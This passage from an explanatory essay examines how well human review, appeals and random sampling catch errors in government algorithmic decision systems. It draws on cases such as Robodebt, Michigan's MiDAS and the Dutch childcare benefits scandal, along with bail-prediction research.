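A software fault produced the most encouraging evidence on human review. Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the 1-to-20 risk score described earlier to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. After the tool launched in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw some incorrect scores. The county took the unusual step of disclosing the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues then compared the scores workers saw with recalculated ones, using data on 11,802 reports.

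Most of the errors in the displayed scores were small, and workers often seemed not to be misled by the larger ones. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. The visits supported their judgement, since social workers accepted for services more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, against 15% of the other families in that band.

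Workers were less successful when the score was too high. The tool marks some high-scoring families for "mandatory" investigation, which a worker can decline only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 57% of the families marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked families. Some of the families marked by mistake may have needed an investigation anyway, since the recalculated score is still only an estimate of risk, though a better one. The recalculation also used records that staff had sometimes updated after the call, which may make the workers look slightly more perceptive than they were.

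The workers had been taking the tool into account. Before the launch they investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for the mandatory mark, and afterwards they investigated 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers coped with the fault because they heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct family history. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, so staff hired later may not do as well.

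Few benefits officials would have these advantages. An official who had two minutes to review a decision, and saw only the same faulty salary figures that the Danish illness benefit system used, would have no reason to object to the decision. To catch the error, the official would need the claimant's payslips and enough time to read them.

### Reviewers' own preferences

People hope that a reviewer will notice when a system discriminates. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in Italy and Germany in 2023 with 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed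 sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

One group of 460 participants chose without AI. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI, which took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants with an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

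The warning had little effect, as participants were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI. Participants who chose without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI participants favoured men instead. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, because participants' own preferences influenced their choices as strongly as they did without AI.

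These professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. The generic AI still made their choices more discriminatory. Experiments with small payments can't reproduce a real hiring decision, but a warning label seems to offer little protection against a biased system.

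Reviewers may also accept advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave Dutch police officers a mock predictive policing system and found that the officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This is useful when the intuition is sound, but it means a fair system will not reliably correct an officer's prejudice.

In experiments on advice about teachers' performance, participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert when other evidence contradicted the advice. But they followed advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear when the experiment was repeated with Dutch civil servants soon after a national scandal over discriminatory childcare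 benefit checks. Awareness of the scandal may have made them more careful.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The 9.0% is a share of all 1,592 people in the public sample, so it isn't the probability that a person who receives incorrect advice will follow it.

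Most of these experiments used scores or short recommendations, and checking a language model's draft is a different task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. Its size varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a psychology overview, adds that people find it harder to tell accurate from inaccurate outputs as systems become more advanced.

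Wrong legal citations and missed documents, the two faults in Nevada's AI-drafted unemployment rulings, call for different checks. A referee can catch a wrong citation by looking it up. But a well-written draft gives no sign that the tool has missed a document, so the referee would have to read the file, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What improves review

Explaining the system's output to reviewers is a popular remedy with poor evidence behind it. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even incorrect ones, and in the Dutch police experiment explanations had no effect on trust. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after receiving an explanation and using the algorithm repeatedly. Training reduces some automation bias but does not eliminate it.

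Asking officials to decide before they see the system's recommendation looks more promising. The official reads the file, records a provisional decision, and only then sees the recommendation. If the two differ, the official has to work out why. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, says this can improve the decisions officials make with the system's help. The procedure also gives the agency a record of how often the recommendation changes officials' minds.

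This method saves little labour, because the official has to decide each claim from scratch. At ten minutes each, the agency's 41,000 refusals would take about 6,800 hours, or more than four full-time posts. And an official who is sent only refusals already knows what the system decided. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in some claims the system had marked for payment, which would also give it a chance of finding wrong payments.

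More time also helps, since time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance, but it matters a lot which cases get that time. With the original 1,370 hours, the agency could give 20 minutes to each of 4,100 refusals. If it picked them at random, about 300 would be false refusals, so even a perfect reviewer would correct half as many as the official who skimmed everything. If staff could identify 4,100 files that contained 1,500 of the false refusals, a reviewer who caught 60% of them would correct 900. Careful review of a few cases therefore corrects more errors than skimming them all only if the agency has some idea of where the system goes wrong.

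Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. In Allegheny County, declining a mandatory investigation required a supervisor's approval, so agreeing with the tool was easier. A benefits agency creates the same incentive if it makes officials justify each override in writing but lets them approve a refusal with one click. It could ask for a short reason in both cases. In interviews after the European experiment, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Formal authority to override won't achieve much if managers reward speed and treat every override as a delay.

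Those participants also asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Without feedback, an official who approves a false refusal may never learn of the mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) regards over-reliance on risk scores among fraud examiners in American agencies as a predictable result of deciding under pressure. He wants agencies to use pilots and audits to study how staff actually use a tool.

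### Planted test cases

An agency can measure its reviewers' attention by planting test cases, which are files for which experts have already settled the right answer. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A reviewer at the benefits agency would see the planted files mixed in with real ones, without knowing which were which. The planted files would include both wrong and correct recommendations to refuse, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

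Suppose the agency plants 200 wrong refusals and 200 correct ones over a year. The official catches 40 of the wrong ones, or 20%, and overturns two of the correct ones, or 1%. With only 200 wrong refusals, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 26%. Even so, the agency now knows that the official misses most wrong refusals, which it could not have learned from the override rate.

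The two rates also allow a rough estimate of *x*, the number of false refusals the system makes. If the official overturns 20% of the false refusals and 1% of the correct ones, the total number of overrides is 0.2*x* + 0.01(41,000 − *x*). The official made 980, so *x* is 3,000. But this estimate depends heavily on the 1% rate. If the official overturns 2% of correct refusals, the same 980 overrides imply fewer than 900 false ones. Two mistakes in 200 planted files are too few to establish whether the rate is 1% or 2%, so the agency would need far more correct files in the test before it could rely on the estimate.

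The results also depend on how realistic the planted files are. If the files contain obvious mistakes, the official will score well and still miss subtle ones. The agency has to update the files as the law and the claims change, make sure they don't trigger real letters or payments, and remove them from any data it later uses for training. It should also avoid using the results mainly to discipline individuals. If the whole team misses the same planted error, the cause is more likely to be the time allowed or the information on screen.

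Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned human review works, and obtain public approval before launch. Planted cases or a trial like the one in Dane County could supply some of the evidence about human review. The process would be slow, and Green applies it to high-stakes decisions. But it would place responsibility with the people who choose the system and set the time allowed for each file.

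### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some people want a human to decide even if review catches few errors. They argue that a government shows respect for a person by having somebody consider the case. Green cites research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising. They also want an identifiable official to answer for the result. An official can also respond to facts that the system's designers did not foresee. Green cites Reuben Binns for the view that individual justice needs human judgement where a decision depends on ethics or context.

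The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejected a general right to have a human decide in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered several grounds for it, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and concluded that none justified a general right. He instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and would address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

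The invented agency shows the appeal of Huq's position. At the assumed catch rate, a right to have an official approve each refusal helps 600 eligible people. A system that halved false refusals would help 1,500, including people who would never have thought to exercise a right. An official's approval also does little for claimants' dignity if it takes two minutes and they never speak to anyone. The Detroit case suggests that a named reviewer can shield the leaders who chose the system from accountability.

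But calibration alone would not protect people the system wrongly refuses. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the facts, so that among people it rates as 7% likely to be eligible, about 7% are. The agency's system could rate every refused claimant as 7.3% likely to be eligible and be perfectly calibrated, while all 3,000 eligible people still went without the benefit. Huq's right would have to cover the rate of false refusals, and who receives them, to be of much use here.

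Cases with unusual facts are the best reason for involving a person. Suppose a claimant's bank records show a large deposit that belongs to her sister, and the system counts it as income. Even a more accurate model might refuse her claim, because most people with such a deposit do have too much money to qualify. She needs someone who can listen to her explanation, look at the evidence and change the decision. An official who spends two minutes on the same bank records is unlikely to do this.

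This supports a narrower right than having a human sign every decision. People should be able to present facts the system lacked to an official with the time and power to act on them, ideally before they lose any money. For everyone else, requiring the agency to measure and limit its false refusals would probably do more good. The two protections also cover different people, since the claimant with her sister's deposit knows that something is wrong, while many other eligible people will assume the refusal was correct.

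## Appeals and complaints as evidence of error

A successful appeal gets the claimant her money and also gives the agency an outside opinion on a decision it got wrong. The agency could use that opinion to look for the same fault in other files and to change the software. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI for Administrative Justice* (2024), agencies often repeat the same errors instead, which creates expensive work for tribunals.

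Evidence of an error can be lost at several points. A claimant may never open the decision letter, may assume the decision is correct, or may miss the deadline to appeal. If she does appeal, the agency may settle before the hearing without recording a reason. If a tribunal rules, the ruling may go to a lawyer who closes the file. Even if that lawyer notices a fault in the software, someone has to tell the people who can change it, and someone has to look for other claimants with the same problem.

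The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), an investigation of four Australian federal bodies, suggests that much of this loss happens inside agencies. About three-quarters of tribunal cases involving the workers' compensation and disability agencies settled. None of the four agencies put much effort into studying why cases settled, and only the workers' compensation agency consistently tracked how often it lost, settled or saw a case withdrawn.

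A successful appeal doesn't always mean the software was wrong. Australian tribunals decide the case afresh and can consider evidence the agency never had. If a claimant wins because she has since found a missing payslip, the agency may need to ask for payslips more clearly, but it doesn't need a new model.

### What 680 appeals reveal

Suppose that 10% of eligible people appeal when the invented benefits agency refuses them, that 1% of ineligible people do the same, and that the tribunal decides every appeal correctly.

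| | Refused | Appeal | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Not eligible | 38,000 | 380 | 0 |
| Total | 41,000 | 680 | 300 |

The agency loses 44% of appeals, but those losses amount to only 0.7% of its refusals. The true share of wrongful refusals is 7.3%, so the first figure makes the agency look worse than it is and the second makes it look better. The agency can't work out the true share from either figure without knowing what fraction of wrongly refused people appeal.

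If an agency wrongly refuses 3,000 eligible people and 10% of them appeal, the tribunal might reverse 300 decisions. It could reverse the same number if a much better system wrongly refused only 1,000 people and 30% of them appealed. An unbiased estimate of the error rate therefore requires checking a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone complained. In the first case, the 2,700 people who never appeal stay in the agency's records as correct refusals, and a developer may later use those records as training labels.

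The 2,000 wrong payments produce no appeals, because the recipients wanted the money. Agencies have to look for these errors themselves, and they often have more reason to look for them than for wrongful rejections. Under a recent American law, states must pay part of the cost of food aid according to their payment error rate, which does not count wrongly rejected applicants. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes how Michigan responded by giving staff an AI tool that helps them check cases line by line before money goes out.

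### Robodebt: the rulings the department ignored

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to June 2020, automatically raised debts against people who had received welfare. It spread the income their employers had reported to the tax office evenly over the period and compared the result with what they had declared each fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$6,500 in one summer and claim benefits later in the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income would be A$250 a fortnight, so her truthful reports of no income would look false. If she couldn't explain the difference to the department's satisfaction, it would demand money back.

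The software did what its designers intended, but the law required the use of actual fortnightly income except in very rare circumstances. The department's lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income was inconsistent with the legislation.

Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, summarised the findings of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry, on the appeals. Between 2016 and 2022, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned income averaging in 431 first-stage decisions and accepted it in around 114. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, held that the method was unlawful. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it legal questions. The department did not attend, and the submission it sent did not address whether averaging was lawful. It later concluded that it had no grounds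 to challenge his decision, but it kept using income averaging and did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases.

The department could do this more easily because the tribunal did not publish first-stage decisions, so other claimants could not cite them. If the department had appealed, the case would have moved to a second stage, where decisions are usually public. A May 2018 recommendation was against challenging one ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

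The department's justification was that tribunal members disagreed. But *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports the Royal Commission's finding that the 114 favourable decisions, unlike Carney's, had not considered the relevant statutory provisions and legal principles. Disagreement among members is also a good reason to ask a higher body for a ruling.

Senior officials did not necessarily know about the rulings. The department's secretary, its most senior official, was legally obliged to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody told the secretary about the adverse ones. The manager of the appeals branch had not read the key 2017 ruling either. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person,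 so the excuse is weak. The department needed only a way to pick out the few that questioned its method, and the Royal Commission found that it had none.

A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems. A senior panel can also issue guidance that most members must consider. Kyrou was confident that these powers would prevent another Robodebt, but he acknowledged that the department could have avoided a panel decision by settling.

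Publishing a tribunal's ruling lets other claimants rely on it, but an agency that disagrees may still carry on until a court stops it. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating a different group of debts. In October the department announced that it would review them using its own interpretation of the law.

### MiDAS: checking the people who did not appeal

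Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed cases in which nobody had appealed, so its figures show how much appeals can miss. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its software, MiDAS, automatically accused people of fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes MiDAS as using fixed "logic trees" rather than a learned model. When employers' wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It recorded deliberate fraud if the person did not reply within 10 or 14 days, or ticked certain answers, even if they had indicated that any false information was unintentional. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment.

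People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only after the deadline. The agency wrote to Kristen Mendyk at a former address, then took almost $6,000 from her wages and tax refunds. She acknowledged reporting the wrong income but said it was a mistake. She also said she learned of the fraud findings only in 2017, when she tried to file another claim.

In August 2017 the agency finished reviewing the fraud findings from this period. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these totals:

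- 4,955 cases had gone through appeals, about 7% of the total.
- Of the 40,195 unappealed cases that the computer alone had decided, the agency reversed 85%.
- Of the 22,589 unappealed cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator, it reversed 44%.

The agency therefore reversed roughly 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed, about nine times the number of cases that went through appeals. In most of the reversed findings, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher error rate, 93%, from an earlier review of only some cases.

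The appeals that did take place were clear evidence of errors in MiDAS. In April 2014 an administrative law judge blamed a fraud finding on a "glitch" in the system, as Government Technology later reported, and many other decisions mentioned the data problem. A state audit found that judges upheld only 8% of the agency's misrepresentation cases and reversed, modified, dismissed or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). But the audit appeared six months after the agency had stopped the automatic findings. By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, and many rulings therefore came too late to be an early warning.

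Warnings also came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer there, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice went "unheeded". It is unclear which director received it. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, one director switched off the automatic findings in August 2015 because staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month she was still disputing the US Labor Department's view that federal rules prohibited automatic findings.

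Holding individuals liable proved difficult. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), an appeals court found for Geskey and the director because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law. Michigan did agree to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people in another case, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

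### The Netherlands: when the appeal court shares the error

Gilman (2026) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal alongside MiDAS and Robodebt, but appeals in the Dutch case failed for a different reason. The Dutch tax authority accused thousands of parents of fraud or demanded that they repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes because of small errors such as missing paperwork. Parents appealed, but for years the highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment, and it changed its position only in October 2019. Until then, anyone who judged the policy by the authority's record in court would have thought it sound.

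In 2017, the national ombudsman and a lawyer inside the Dutch tax authority both warned that the agency had treated parents wrongly. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the courts and parliament as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

The tax authority also used a learned risk model to help choose which applications officials examined, and one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An appeal against repayment would not normally reveal this, because the court would look at whether the parent had the right receipts, not whether a Dutch parent with the same missing receipt would have escaped a check. Finding that kind of error requires comparing the people the system selected with those it did not.

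### Canada's visa triage and the search for hidden criteria

Some people who suspect an error ask strangers how to reapply instead of appealing. Das, Ahmed and colleagues studied this among applicants for temporary Canadian visas in *Is This Not Enough?* (2026). Canada's immigration department separates routine applications from complex ones with a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. The model can approve an applicant's eligibility, but only officers can refuse an application. The department says officers do not see the model's rules or analysis.

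Das and colleagues compared official documents about the model with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums. About 5% of the posts fell into groups about these visas. In one post, a friend of an applicant described a visa refusal for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The applicant had declared C$1,500 for the stay, but the officer refused the visa partly on the grounds of insufficient finances. "Is this not enough?" the friend asked. Other posters compared bank balances, property and family ties, or asked whether an American visa would speed things up. They seldom disputed that a refusal was legitimate, and mostly wanted to know what to change next time.

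These posts are not a representative sample, and applicants couldn't tell whether the model had affected their cases. Still, the posts include details that the department would need in order to spot a badly applied rule. If a second application succeeds, the department may record one correct refusal and one correct approval, even if the first decision was wrong. Das and colleagues warn that guessing may encourage applicants to misrepresent themselves, which would create more checks and delays for others. They also warn that people with unusual circumstances get less useful advice.

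Delay is even harder to detect through appeals. The model speeds up straightforward cases, while complex ones can wait for months. An applicant who misses a wedding because her file is still in the queue has no refusal to appeal.

### Appeals written with AI

Language models make it much easier to write an appeal. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) reports that they have drastically increased the work of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% rise in its workload over three years (The Next Web, *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*). An English court recently reported that its public law cases had risen by 35% in a year. The London barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2026) thinks the rise is surely connected with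 AI, but the court's figure doesn't establish that.

Tomlinson and Meers (2026) point out in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* that an increase in appeals can be a sign that more people have access to justice. With AI's help, someone who was wrongly refused but struggles with official language may now be able to explain what happened. AI can also produce a worse text than the person would have written alone. The law firm CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* describes complaints that are longer and may contain inaccurate or irrelevant material, which staff must still investigate.

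Suppose AI raises the appeal rate at the invented agency from 10% to 20% among eligible people, and from 1% to 5% among the others. The number of appeals rises from 680 to 2,500, and 600 of them succeed. Twice as many eligible people get their benefit, but the share of appeals that succeed falls from 44% to 24%. The decision system hasn't changed, and 2,400 eligible people still haven't appealed, yet a manager could easily conclude from the lower success rate that the system has improved or that most appellants are wasting time.

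Agencies should be wary of comparing reversal rates from before and after AI tools for writing appeals became common. They also need to record why the tribunal reversed a decision, as well as what the claimant argued, because thousands of appeals may now contain the same generic arguments. Some of the extra appeals may be fraudulent, but making appeals harder to file would also keep out eligible people. The tools also don't help people who never learn of the decision.

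### Representatives of the people affected

Advocates who handle many cases can notice patterns that a single claimant can't. After the MiDAS audit, Deb Fragel, who helped people with unemployment claims in Michigan, said, "This is what we were trying to tell the agency the whole time." The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a reference group to report the experiences of people on income support. It also wanted future legal aid funding to reflect the public role of legal aid services, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

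Anna Lenhart proposes a more formal role for people affected by AI decisions in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026). She wants the federal government to try including their representatives in procurement and in setting technical standards. Her model is a US Food and Drug Administration programme that recruits and trains patients to help oversee drug development, including how companies design trials and measure results.

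Lenhart recognises that such schemes can exploit participants or exist only for show. Paying participants would help with exploitation, since a person living on benefits can't spend weeks reading contracts for free. However, a representative who depends on the agency's money may hesitate to criticise it. Her proposal concentrates on decisions made before launch. To find errors in a running system, representatives would need regular access to appeal results and the right to a written answer when they report a pattern.

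### Turning appeals into corrections

An agency first needs to record the reason for each reversal or settlement, such as a wrong rule, faulty data, missing evidence or an official's misjudgement. Michigan did this during its review. By May 2017 it had overturned 6,872 findings among cases with some staff involvement. Of these, 72% came from averaging wages over a whole quarter, essentially the error behind Robodebt, and another 15% depended on new information from claimants, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Correcting the averaging rule would have prevented most of the reversed findings, while the agency needed better contact with claimants to address the cases involving new information.

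A code is useful only if the agency uses it to search for similar cases. Suppose the invented agency refused 1,200 people with two part-time jobs, and a faulty rule made 600 of those refusals wrong. At the usual rates, 60 of the wrongly refused people appeal and win, and six of the others appeal and lose. After 60 reversals with the same code, someone should pull the other 1,134 files. Of these, 540 (48%) are false refusals, compared with about 83 in a random selection of the same size. At 20 minutes a file, the search would take 378 hours.

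The agency should then reopen these cases without waiting for anyone to apply. Many people who missed the first letter would also miss a letter inviting them to ask for a review. When Michigan posted Mendyk a notice of its new decision in 2016, it came back as undeliverable. The agency must also decide what to do if the evidence is no longer available. Michigan reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures. This rule probably cleared some people who had committed fraud, but it meant that missing evidence counted against the state, which had made the accusation.

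Agencies may object that one ruling shouldn't disturb thousands of settled decisions. Australia's disability agency told the Ombudsman that most of its appeals turn on their own facts, and tribunals do make mistakes. A search could start only after several reversals with the same code, or after a single ruling that a rule is unlawful. After such a ruling, the agency should have a fixed period to appeal it or apply it to everyone. The federal judge in the Robodebt class action similarly said that the government could have prevented the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or by appealing to a court.

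The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended the weaker measure of quarterly reports to senior executives and decision-makers on themes, reversal rates and lessons from settlements. These reports would help agencies that want to improve. A duty to search for and reopen other affected cases would bind agencies whether or not they want to improve, but it relies on somebody appealing first. If a faulty rule affected only people who can't read the refusal letter, the agency might receive no appeals and never start a search.

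## Missing outcomes and the use of random samples

An agency can find unreported errors only by checking cases that drew no complaints. Even this is not enough for some decisions, because the decision prevents the event that would have shown whether it was right.

Bail is the usual example of missing outcomes. Court records show whether a defendant released before trial came to her hearing and whether police arrested her again, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose judges release 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of the 800 (15%) miss court or commit a crime. If the judges are good at spotting danger, perhaps 60% of the 200 people they jailed would have done the same. If they had picked those 200 by lottery, the figure would be about 15%, but the court's records would look the same.

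The selective labels problem arises when outcomes exist only for cases that officials treated in a certain way. It affects training because a model can learn only from the people judges released. For example, judges might jail most young men charged with burglary and release only those whose parents come to court and promise to watch them. If most of the released men behave and the file doesn't mention the parents, the model learns that young men charged with burglary are safe to release.

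Missing outcomes also affect testing. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that made small loans. If the AI would have rejected a borrower whom a loan officer had accepted, he could check whether the borrower repaid, but there was no loan to check when the officer had rejected someone the AI would have accepted. He could therefore test whether the AI would avoid bad loans, but not whether it would find good borrowers whom the officers had missed.

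Missing outcomes are easier to recover for benefit claims, because an expert who obtains a refused claimant's payslips can still work out whether she qualified. The benefits agency lacks these outcomes only because nobody has checked the refused claims.

### What lenient judges reveal

Some judges release many more people than others, and many courts assign defendants to judges by rota. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses these differences between judges in a method called contraction.

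Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail (they miss court or commit a crime). The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 fail. Researchers rank the lenient judge's 900 by an algorithm's risk score and treat the riskiest 200 as if the judge had jailed them. That leaves 700 people, as many as the strict judge released, and the researchers know all their outcomes because the lenient judge did release them. If 80 of them failed, using the score would have led to 25 fewer failures than the strict judge's decisions, with the same number of people in jail.

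This comparison relies on several assumptions. The two caseloads must be alike, which they wouldn't be if the strict judge sat only on weekend nights. A defendant's behaviour must depend on whether she was released, not on who or what made the decision. The judges must care about the outcome the researchers count. If the strict judge was mainly trying to prevent violence, fewer missed hearings don't prove that the algorithm would do the job better.

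Contraction also tests the algorithm combined with a lenient judge, who decides first before the algorithm jails more people, rather than the algorithm alone. Suppose the algorithm by itself would release 660 of the 900 people the lenient judge released and 40 of the 100 that judge jailed. If 72 of the 660 failed, the algorithm's total could be anywhere from 72 to 112 failures, because the outcomes for the other 40 are unknown. The strict judge's 105 falls within that range, so we can't tell from the records which is better. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who studied the Wisconsin bail trial, found a way to narrow such ranges by combining outcomes from both halves of a trial. D'Amour notes that the range can't get any narrower without further assumptions about how the human decisions were made.

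*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) used bail records from New York City to simulate an algorithm's release decisions. In the simulations, the algorithm could cut failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures. The algorithm released some people whom judges had jailed, and the study estimated their behaviour from that of released defendants with similar records. These estimates would be too optimistic if judges had good reasons for jailing people that were not recorded in the file, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. Differences in leniency between judges offer a partial check, because lenient judges release many people of the kind that strict judges jail.

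Even the most lenient judge jails some people, and the law may rule out bail for others. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in the missing outcomes by assuming that experts are right when they consistently treat a type of case as high-risk. But experts can also agree because they share a prejudice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still gives only a range of possible results when judges have information that the algorithm lacks. An exact answer requires assuming that the file records everything relevant to whose outcome becomes known, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release.

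### Why overrides are poor labels

When an official overrides an AI system's decision, the override may reflect something the official knew and the algorithm didn't, or it may bring back human bias and error, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A developer who treated every override as a correction would mostly be training the system on the decisions of judges who did worse than the algorithm.

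At the hypothetical benefits agency, 380 of the 980 overrides were mistaken, so 39% of them would be false labels. The approvals are a bigger problem, because the 2,400 false refusals that the official missed now look as if a person had confirmed them.

### Random sample review

In a random sample review, the agency picks cases at random, regardless of the system's decision or whether anyone appealed, and experts decide them again. The experts shouldn't see the system's decision until they have made their own. They also need the power to ask for missing documents.

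If the agency samples 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions, it should find about 30 false refusals and 20 wrong payments, an error rate of 5%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 3.6% and 6.4%. Estimates for parts of the caseload are less precise. About 410 of the sampled decisions would be refusals, and an estimated 7.3% of these would be false, plus or minus 2.5 points. Only about 12 of the 1,000 decisions would be refusals of people with two part-time jobs, the group affected by the faulty rule in the appeals example. An expert might notice that six of these people were eligible, but a random sample is a poor way to find faults that affect so few people.

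Detecting a change takes many more cases because both the old and the new estimate are uncertain. The table shows how many decisions the agency must sample in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise (80% power). The calculations use a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and a review time of 20 minutes per file.

| Rise in the error rate | Files in each period | Hours in each period |
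|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 6% | 8,150 | 2,700 |
| From 5% to 7% | 2,200 | 740 |
| From 5% to 10% | 430 | 140 |

A one-point rise would mean 1,000 more mistakes a year, yet an agency that samples 1,000 files a year would probably miss it. The numbers in the table hardly depend on the size of the caseload, so an agency with a million claims would need a sample of about the same size. Random review therefore costs big agencies less per claim than small ones.

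The experts' own mistakes also distort the result. If they wrongly decide 2% of files, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's, they will disagree with the system in about 6.8% of cases when its true error rate is 5%. If they tend to make the same mistakes as the system, the measured rate will be too low. Having a second expert settle each disagreement helps with unrelated mistakes but not with shared ones. An agency could also use AI systems to check other AI systems, but it would need cases that experts had decided to test the checkers.

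Some agencies already sample their own decisions. Under the US Labor Department's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme, states investigate random samples of unemployment claims, including denied ones. But an agency that runs its own checks has some control over what counts as success. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) describe Sunnyvale, a Californian city that the Clinton administration held up as a model of performance measurement. When the city's performance index fell, it changed the weights, and when that didn't help, it dropped the overall measure. Engstrom and Ho expect agencies to have little incentive to look for failures in their AI, because agencies would rather advertise successes.

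### Setting cases aside for officials

Reviewing a random sample of cases shows how often the system is wrong, but not whether officials would do better. To find out, Engstrom and Ho propose "prospective benchmarking", in which an agency adopting an AI tool sets aside a random group of cases for officials to decide without it. The US Social Security Administration, for example, has software called Insight that flags errors in judges' draft decisions on disability benefits. It could switch Insight off for randomly chosen cases and compare the results. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also have investigators work some cases without seeing risk scores.

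Random choice is essential for testing whether a change reduces errors. The Social Security Administration also tried grouping similar cases, and compared branches that volunteered with branches that refused. The volunteers may have had more motivated managers, so a drop in errors wouldn't show that the grouping worked.

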